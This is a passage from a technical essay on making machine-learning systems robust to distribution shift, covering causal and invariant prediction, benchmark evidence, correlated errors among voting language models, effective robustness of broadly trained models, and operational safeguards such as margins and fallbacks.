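A system can use new labels to catch up after a change, or it can rely only on relations that should survive the change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease. Such a model can miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

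The tube accompanies a collapsed lung only because of the order in which a hospital does things, and a new routine could end that. The appearance of a collapsed lung depends on anatomy, which hospital routine doesn't affect. More generally, the world contains many separate mechanisms, and most changes alter only a few of them. A model that predicts an outcome from its direct causes should keep working as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, even if other mechanisms change. Such a model can therefore withstand changes its designers never imagined, whereas an ambiguity set protects only against the changes it contains.

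### A cause and a consequence

Suppose a hospital estimates the severity $Y$ of a poisoning from the patient's exposure $X_1$ to the toxin and the dose $X_2$ of a drug that the doctors gave:

$$Y = X_1 + U_Y, \qquad X_2 = sY + U_2$$

We measure each variable from its average, and $X_1$, $U_Y$ and $U_2$ are independent with variance 1. In hospital A, sicker patients get more of the drug, so $s = 1$. Doctors in hospital C worry about side effects and give the sickest patients the least, so $s = -1$.

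With data from hospital A, the best predictor is $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for exposure alone. In hospital C, the exposure model's error is still 1, but the two-feature model's error rises to 3.5. More data from hospital A would not reduce the two-feature model's error there. In a similar simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the error of a model trained in the ordinary way grew about 18-fold after the reversal, regardless of the size of the training set.

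For other values of $s$, the error of the two-feature model is

$$\frac{(1-s)^2 + (2-s)^2 + 1}{4}$$

This error stays below 1 as $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.38, so the link between severity and dose can weaken by more than 60% before the causal model becomes the better choice.

The formal argument for causal predictors concerns the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it as follows:

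$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that can result from setting the features to arbitrary values without changing the mechanism that generates $Y$. An adversary who can set the dose to any value can make the error of a model that uses it arbitrarily large, so the model with the lowest worst-case error gives the dose no weight. This is a form of DRO in which the features can change without limit but the mechanism is fixed, and it assumes that the data include all the direct causes of $Y$.

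### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability*, which they set out in 2011, uses a causal graph to determine when a result from one setting applies in another. The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. To compare two settings, the analyst adds a node $S$ with arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between them. For the two hospitals, this gives

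$$X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow S$$

A set of features has the same relation to $Y$ in both settings if it blocks every path between $S$ and $Y$. Including a variable blocks any path that runs straight through it or branches out from it. A path is already blocked at a variable where two of its arrows meet, such as $X_2$, but including that variable or anything it causes opens the path. The exposure model therefore transfers, but the two-feature model does not. Interpreting a high dose requires knowing the hospital, because it means a very ill patient in hospital A and a mildly ill one in hospital C.

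A feature can be safe to use in a new population even if it is not a cause of the outcome. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, one of which depends on skin tone. In a population with different skin tones, the model has to drop that symptom, but it can keep the other if the mechanism that produces it is the same there.

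Sometimes a result transfers only after a recalculation. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment shortens an illness by 10 days in young people and 4 days in old people. The average benefit is 8.2 days in a city where 70% of patients are young and 5.8 days in one where 30% are. The second figure is valid without a new trial if the cities differ only in the ages of their patients. If $S$ also has an arrow to recovery, for instance because another strain is circulating, the graph does not justify the calculation. Kostin and colleagues stress that we cannot tell from data in the first setting alone whether a set of features is invariant between the two. We need to know the graph and what has changed.

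### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can supply part of this knowledge. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, works like this:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the relation of the outcome to that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the features that all of these subsets have in common.

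If the same mechanism produces the outcome everywhere and there are no hidden common causes, the returned features are direct causes of the outcome, barring errors in the tests.

Suppose we add hospital B, where $s = 0.5$. With enough data, every subset that contains the dose fails and exposure alone passes. But if exposure has the same distribution in A and B, so does severity, and the empty subset passes too. The method returns only the features shared by every passing subset, so it returns nothing. If the patients in B had higher exposures on average, the empty subset would fail and the method would return exposure.

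Kostin and colleagues say that the method often returns nothing in practice. On their gene-expression data, no subset passed. They also give an example with two causes, only one of which differs between the training environments. The method returns that cause alone, and a model built on it has unlimited error when the other cause shifts.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is impractical with many features, and a single pixel is not a cause of anything useful. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a representation $\phi(x)$ of the input together with a final predictor $w$:

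$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same final predictor to be the best one in every environment. Because this is hard to compute, the practical version fixes the final predictor at the number 1 and penalises any environment in which a different multiplier would reduce the loss:

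$$\min_\phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

With hospitals A and B as training environments, the representation $X_1 + X_2$ violates the constraint because its best multiplier is 0.50 in A and 0.57 in B. Exposure alone satisfies the constraint, with a best multiplier of 1 in both hospitals.

The dose alone satisfies it too, with a best multiplier of 2/3 in both hospitals. Its errors of 0.67 and 1.33 have the same total as the exposure model's two errors of 1, so the objective does not favor exposure. In hospital C, the dose model's error would be 6. A third training hospital where the dose did not depend on severity would rule out the dose model, because the best multiplier there would be 0.

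IRM therefore needs enough environments that differ in the right ways. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that IRM has no significant advantage over ERM when there are few environments. Large networks add another problem, which also made group DRO fail. If a network fits every training example exactly, its loss is zero in every environment, so no multiplier can reduce it and the constraint holds whatever features the network uses.

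The method can also fail when there are hidden causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated data in which an unobserved variable, whose average differed between environments, affected both the feature and the outcome. The outcome rose with the feature within each environment, but ordinary regression on the pooled data fitted a negative slope. They report similar behaviour from IRM and group DRO.

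### DomainBed

IRM is a method for *domain generalisation*, which means training a model on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, for use in another. By 2020 there were many such methods, but researchers had tested them with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets using the same software, DomainBed. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best results on all seven.

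That comparison is old, but later results are similar. Vuong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM on five of the DomainBed data sets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

Most of these data sets were not built to test reversals. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that only one of the seven, Coloured MNIST, focuses on spurious correlations. It contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, and in one domain this relation reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the standard methods did badly on the reversed domain. They did much better when the training data also included a domain with reversed colours, just as a third hospital helps IRM.

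### Nastl and Hardt's test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt asked a simpler question, whether causal features make a model more reliable in new places. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from the TableShift collection. The new domains included other states and other groups of people. Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these tasks, so they sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, with 25 features in all, the groups were as follows:

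| Group | Rule | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking | 4 |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those that may affect the outcome or that affect it and are affected by it | Obesity, diet | 17 |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature | High blood pressure, heart disease | 6 |

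For each group, they tuned many kinds of model on the original domain and tested them on the new one, training 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both domains, to within the margin of error.

The causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the move to the new domain in seven tasks. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features.

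Methods that search for causes did no better. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, neither IRM nor four related methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

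To check how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. A few subsets beat the full set, all in the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions are not evidence for using causal features.

The strict causal group was often too small to be a fair test. For predicting hospital deaths, it had five of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal group is a better test of the theory. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable from the full set's, so leaving out the non-causal features brought no visible gain in robustness.

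Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. One assumption is that the causal mechanism stays the same, but they note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee and had much less effect in California.

### Were these the right shifts?

Defenders of causal methods reply that the usual tests contain few shifts of the kind that the methods guard against. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often also more accurate on shifted data. This pattern should break if some models gained accuracy from a correlation that reversed in the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited widely used data sets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that the pattern holds in most of them, which suggests that those data sets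 cannot be used to tell whether a model depends on spurious features.

Average accuracy can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate after the shift. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find a few groups by chance, but groups this large are harder to dismiss as chance.

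This reply weakens the evidence against causal methods, but it doesn't establish that they work or how often harmful reversals occur. The shifts between states and between groups of people in Nastl and Hardt's data are real. A designer who expects similar shifts has little reason to discard features, but a hospital about to change its treatment routine or record system has a much better reason to do so.

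*CAFE* (2026) offers some evidence for causal methods on tabular data. It uses an estimated causal graph to guide, but not restrict, the construction of new features. In tests that altered the inputs but kept the causal mechanism fixed, the case in which theory favours causal methods, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of methods guided by correlation. On real census data, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a leading correlation-based method did worse than a model with no constructed features.

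### Missing causes

Reddy and colleagues instead argue that Nastl and Hardt got their result because important causes are missing from the data and non-causal features partly stand in for them.

Suppose $Y = X + U$, where $U$ is not recorded. In training, $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1, but its mean rises to 2 in the new setting. The causal model uses $X$ as its prediction of $Y$, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to 5. Suppose we also have a feature $Z = U + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, which has no effect on $Y$. The best model in training is then $X + Z/2$, and its error rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because $Z$ rises along with $U$. The English-proficiency variable that helped in Puerto Rico may have worked similarly.

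Reddy and colleagues also repeated the comparison of feature groups on eight TableShift data sets. They averaged over five random settings per method instead of tuning each one. These are the average accuracies in the new domains, in per cent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
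| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx, which penalises unequal losses across environments | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, nearly all of the gain over the causal group came from the arguably causal features. Three of the five methods did slightly better without the remaining features, so the advantage of using all features seems to depend on the method and its tuning.

Their evidence that hidden causes are common is weaker. They estimated how much the outcome depends on the environment once the features are known, and got values between 1.88 and 2.13 on seven of the eight data sets. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right. But hidden causes are plausible in almost any survey, and the example shows how badly they can harm a purely causal model.

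### When invariance pays

Vuong and colleagues distinguish the necessary conditions for a model to work in every domain from the sufficient ones. The model must be optimal in all the training domains, and its representation must keep all the information about the causes of the outcome. Guaranteeing that the model works in every domain requires more, such as training domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. Nobody can check that with only a few domains, and methods that strongly enforce invariance may discard information the model needs.

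Many methods force the representations of all domains to have the same distribution. Suppose dogs appear in 80% of the pictures in one domain and 20% in another. If the representations have identical distributions, the model must predict "dog" equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 60%. Another method penalises the amount of information in the representation. When Vuong and colleagues raised that penalty from 1 to its usual value of 100, accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%.

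Kostin and colleagues calculate how large a shift must be before invariance is worth its cost. In their example, two causes $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up, with noise, to the outcome $Y$. Two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$, each equal $Y$ plus noise, and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new setting, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift by $t$, while the mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same. The mean squared errors are:

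| Features used | Formula | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with the stable symptom outperforms the full model when $t$ exceeds about 1.22. A model with the causes alone does so only when the shift exceeds about 2.45, twice as large. Much of the accuracy lost by predicting from causes alone therefore comes from dropping consequences that would have stayed reliable.

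A designer seldom knows $t$ or which symptoms are stable, but may have a few labelled examples from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues use them to choose among models trained on the old data:

1. Train one model on the old data for each set of features that might be invariant, and one on all the features.
2. With half of the new labels, fit a model from scratch, and discard every old model whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, use the new model.
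3. With the other half, combine the remaining models, discard those far from the combination, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

The number of new labels needed to tell which of two models has the lower error in the new setting is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors there. Kostin and colleagues proved that with far fewer labels, no method can reliably get the benefit of the better model. In the example, choosing between the full model and the one with the stable symptom takes about ten times as many labels at $t = 1.5$ as at $t = 3$, though a wrong choice at $t = 1.5$ raises the error by only 0.08.

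In the simulations, four new labels were enough to find a good model when the shift was small or large. At medium shifts, the procedure with four labels did worse than the best invariant model, especially when it had more candidates to choose from. Using eight labels closed much of that gap. Causal knowledge helped most at medium shifts because it reduced the number of candidates.

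## Using several methods and broader training

Most of the techniques so far produce a single model, and the system fails in situations that model cannot handle. Dietterich opened his address with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that people usually know several ways to do a thing, so if one fails they try another.

Suppose a warehouse robot estimates its position from a camera and, separately, from the turning of its wheels, and neither program models smoke or spilt oil. Smoke disrupts only the camera estimate, and oil, which makes the wheels slip, disrupts only the wheel estimate. The robot can therefore cope with either hazard if it uses the right estimate. But a disagreement between the two shows only that something is wrong, not which estimate is at fault.

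### A portfolio that can check its answers

This difficulty disappears when a method can tell whether it has succeeded. A *satisfiability solver* takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such programs to verify hardware and software. Many solvers exist, and one that is fast on some formulas can be hopeless on others. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe a system that combines them. In the version that Dietterich discusses, it works like this:

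1. Run one solver for 5 seconds and another for 2 seconds. Together they solve roughly half of the problems.
2. If both fail, compute 48 features of the formula, such as the number of variables.
3. Use these features to predict how well each of seven solvers would do.
4. Run the most promising one for the rest of the time.

On 1,490 hand-made problems, with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, the best single solver solved 80% and SATzilla solved 92%. A selector that always chose the right solver would have solved all of them, so SATzilla's failures on the other 8% were due to imperfect selection. SATzilla's designers looked for solvers whose running times were relatively uncorrelated. Two solvers that each fail on 20% of problems would both fail on only 4% if their failures were independent, but on 20% if they failed on the same problems.

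A solver that finds a solution can check it by putting the values into the formula, though a claim that no solution exists is harder to check. Dietterich stresses that combinations of learned models can't check their answers this way. Nothing in a photograph confirms that "caddisfly" is the right name, so classifiers usually have to vote.

### What a vote is worth

If three classifiers each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

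$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Suppose three methods, each wrong 10% of the time, vote between two possible answers. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time. Most of the benefit of voting disappears at much lower correlations. In the model of correlated voters in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the vote's error rate is 7.3% when the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.3, and 8.8% when it is 0.5.

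A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ voters into an effective number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

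Voting can also do harm when the members differ in quality. If one classifier has an error rate of 5% and two others 20%, a vote among them is wrong 5.6% of the time even if their errors are independent. Adding correlation makes it worse. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The table puts their result beside Kohli's, with accuracies in per cent:

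| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

Comparing the vote with the best single model slightly understates the value of voting, because the best model is known only after the test. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A user without labelled examples could easily have picked a worse model, and on MNLI the vote beat the average member by about 4.5 points. Voting is therefore more useful for avoiding a bad choice of model than for exceeding the best one.

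### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

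Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. One wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that the test marks as a mistake. But correlated errors also appear without answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

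For a large group of models, the more useful figure is how often every member is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate $\beta$. A vote or selector that returns one of the members' answers can be right at most $1-\beta$ of the time. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Perfect selection would therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Seventeen is a small number, and some may be marking errors, since an earlier version of Chen's marking program misjudged long-winded answers.

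Correlations between the errors of pairs of models cannot determine $\beta$. Suppose three models are each wrong half of the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the number of wrong models is always even, the three are never all wrong at once. If it is always odd, they are all wrong a quarter of the time. A designer therefore has to measure joint failures directly.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models got the same ten wrong. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference.

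Chen also tried choosing a method for each problem, as SATzilla does. Four selectors captured almost none of the possible gain, apparently because the text of a question contains little information about which model will get it right. Voting without selecting the models was worse. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on the harder test and 2 points below on the easier one.

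Independence did help when the members were about equally good. Votes among three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best one. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to lower that correlation on competition mathematics by telling a single model to use a different strategy on each attempt, but this did not work.

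Buying systems from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed on the same 11. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture, so a hospital that checked one system's reading with another would not have discovered the error that way. The benchmark concentrates on unusual cases, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often these systems fail on ordinary patients.

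### Enlarging the model

Voting cannot fill a gap that all the models share. Three classifiers trained on the same 54 insect groups must all label a leaf as an insect. Disagreement about which insect it is would be a useful warning, but the classifiers might all agree.

The other remedy is to make the model cover more of the world. In 2016 Dietterich thought that AI systems failed mainly because they "have a model of almost nothing". His example was a program that captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair". It had learned what pictures labelled "cat" and "chair" look like, and it added "sitting" because people often use the word in such captions. It had no information about how large cats are or the possibility that the cat would soon leave.

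The best-known attempt to supply such knowledge by hand is CYC, a collection of common-sense facts and rules that Doug Lenat's team spent decades writing. Later systems extracted facts from the web, and Google built a network of millions of objects and relationships for its search engine. Every addition may introduce an error, which reasoning can spread. If each fact has a 0.99 probability of being right, and errors are independent, a conclusion that needs 20 facts has only an 82% chance of all 20 being correct. Search companies can find many of these errors because users make millions of queries a day, but a rarely used system gets much less correction.

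Dietterich also wanted computers to understand things in more than one way. Minsky's example was an arch made of toy blocks, which can be described as two upright blocks with a third across the top, or as something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. A program with both descriptions might recognise an oddly shaped arch that fits only one of them.

Foundation models went much further than hand-built collections. Dietterich considered their knowledge very broad but possibly unreliable. In the study of Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models wrote free answers without internet access, only about half of the legal rules they cited were right. The rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. A reader without legal training may find such errors harder to notice than if the models had not covered Colombian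 law at all.

### Measuring robustness against ordinary accuracy

A broadly trained model may do well on unfamiliar data simply because it is a better model all round. To separate the two, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 called *effective robustness*. They first plotted many ordinary networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on standard ones. The points lay close to a curve $b$, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy. For a model $f$,

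$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - b\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary networks with 75% standard accuracy usually get 61% on the shifted images, a network with the same standard accuracy that gets 68% on them has an effective robustness of 7 points. This measure avoids rewarding a model for a small drop that comes from poor standard accuracy. Most of the robust training methods that Taori and colleagues tested gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, but training on much more data sometimes helped.

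In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and captions collected from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on the benchmark's own examples. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same standard accuracy. The figures are in per cent:

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
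| Standard ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |

These gains are large, but researchers disagree about what caused them. CLIP may have learned what a banana looks like in any style, or it may have trained on so many sketches of bananas that sketches were not a distribution shift for it. OpenAI searched the training data for copies of test images and found that they rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out duplicated test images as the main explanation, but the gains could still come from training on other sketches.

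Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the web images that most resembled the test images, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's photographs are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests but stayed well ahead of ImageNet models overall. In 2024 they filtered by style instead and trained models only on photographs. Much of the advantage on drawings and other renditions disappeared. They concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation.

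"Illusion" is too strong a word for a user who needs to classify sketches, since the model does classify them. But the two experiments suggest that broad training helps mostly with the kinds of image it includes, even if it includes nothing close to the particular test image. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues raised a related objection to effective robustness as a measure. ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet but CLIP was not, and when they also accounted for accuracy on data like CLIP's training set, CLIP's effective robustness shrank.

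Broad training in one respect also does not guarantee robustness in another. The large robot policy, for example, handled changed gravity but not blurred images. Outsiders cannot settle such questions for most commercial language models because they cannot inspect the training data, but they can write new test questions and keep them private.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google did this for questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ask models to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, for instance, or to follow an arrow. They built the test as follows:

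1. Write a new question that tests one simple skill, and keep it only if at least one of five recent models gets it wrong at least once in four tries.
2. Write variants that change names, order or layout but need the same reasoning. Each must also defeat at least one model.
3. Give the original question to four people, and drop the whole family if fewer than three answer correctly.
4. Remove ambiguous families, and cut each remaining one to four questions.

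This left 544 questions in 136 families, and 432 of the questions remain private. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in a row. By this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

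Some of that drop comes from how the strict measure is calculated. If a model gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong, its score for that family falls from 1 to 1/3, because only a third of the ways to choose four of the six tries avoid the mistake. If a model was right 97.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time but scored 92.4% on the strict measure, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. Giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of at least one right answer only to 97.9%.

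Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one question in nearly every family of similar questions. This seems doubtful for the best model, because success on three questions in a family does not show that it could have solved a fourth that it fails on every try. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

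Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted in 23%. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it 84% of the time. Because 58% of the questions contain images, visual errors are overrepresented, but by less than the 73% figure alone suggests. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

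In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the standard answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Broad training may contribute to this kind of mistake, because a model trained without the original riddle would not have learned the standard answer.

The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because its authors chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. It also does not show that people are more reliable. A single person got 91% of the original questions right, with errors usually due to carelessness, and nobody asked people to answer all the variants repeatedly.

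The exam is more useful as evidence of what kind of failure remains. Mugs, keys and arrows are not new to these models, which often answer a nearly identical question correctly. Most of the failures therefore look like model errors rather than unmodelled phenomena, which fits Dietterich's view of broad training. The exam doesn't show how the models would handle objects that are new to them.

The models also share many of their failures. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. Checking one model's answer to that variant against another's would usually have given no reason to doubt it.

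## Safeguards around the model in operation

Even a broadly trained system will meet situations that none of its models handles well, so engineers also build protection around the model. Dietterich describes the usual method for safety-critical systems. Engineers define an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system may run, and list the known hazards, or situations likely to lead to harm. They set a margin of safety around each hazard, then look for the best way to control the system without entering the margins. If something still goes wrong, the system needs a simpler fallback, such as stopping, and people who can take over or give advice.

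### Limits, margins and fallbacks

A limit on where a system operates is easier to enforce than a limit on the conditions it operates in. A robotaxi can stay off freeways by checking a map, but it can avoid construction zones only if it recognises them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that driverless taxis run by Waymo drove into active construction zones in May 2026, and that three more entered a closed section of a Californian freeway in November, despite restrictions and corrective measures after the first incidents. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's cars from all freeways. A week later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

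Margins depend on the model used to calculate them. A car at speed $v$ that takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $vt + v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to react, it needs 13.3 metres on a dry road where $a = 6\ \text{m/s}^2$, but 21.7 metres on a wet one where $a = 3\ \text{m/s}^2$. A margin of 15 metres is enough only on the dry road.

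A fallback should not rely on whatever has just failed. For driverless cars, the fallback is usually a safe stop, which works for most single faults. But a stopped car is an obstacle, and the harm it does depends on where it stands and how many others have stopped nearby.

### From an alarm to a repair

Suppose the insect survey's detector rejects a photograph. The system leaves the specimen out of the count and stores the picture with its anomaly score. A taxonomist examines the specimen under a microscope, and the repair depends on the cause:

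| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| A known stonefly in a poor photograph | Take another picture, and improve the lighting if this happens often |
| A species outside the 54 groups | Collect and label examples, add a group and retrain |
| A leaf covering part of a known insect | Make the classifier less confident when something hides the insect, or add a camera angle |

Dietterich considers the new species an easy case and the covered insect a harder one. Even the easy case takes time, because entomologists collected about 100 specimens for each of the original groups. Until they have enough specimens of the new species, the system has to keep rejecting it. After retraining, the team must test the old groups again and reset the rejection threshold, because adding a group changes the scores.

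A new hazard is even harder to handle because engineers must first work out when it occurs, which may require new variables and sensors, and then retrain the controller to avoid it.

Software can sometimes partly automate the search for an anomaly's cause. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes a method for TAHMO, a network of more than 500 weather stations in Africa. An unlikely combination of temperature and humidity suggests a broken sensor, but not which one. The program therefore also computes anomaly scores for other views of the data, such as recent temperatures alone, and looks for the sensor faults that best explain all the scores. For example, if exactly one of the two sensors has failed, each is equally likely to be the broken one. Recent temperatures might look normal 95% of the time with a working thermometer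 and 10% of the time with a broken one. If they look normal, the humidity sensor is at fault with probability $0.95/(0.95+0.10) \approx 90\%$. The method considers only the causes on its list, so it might attribute the effects of a tree growing over the station to a broken sensor.

### Why optimised systems can be fragile

Dietterich calls engineered systems "robust yet fragile" because they withstand the hazards their designers listed but can fail badly under others. He draws on Jean Carlson and John Doyle's theory, which attributes this to optimisation.

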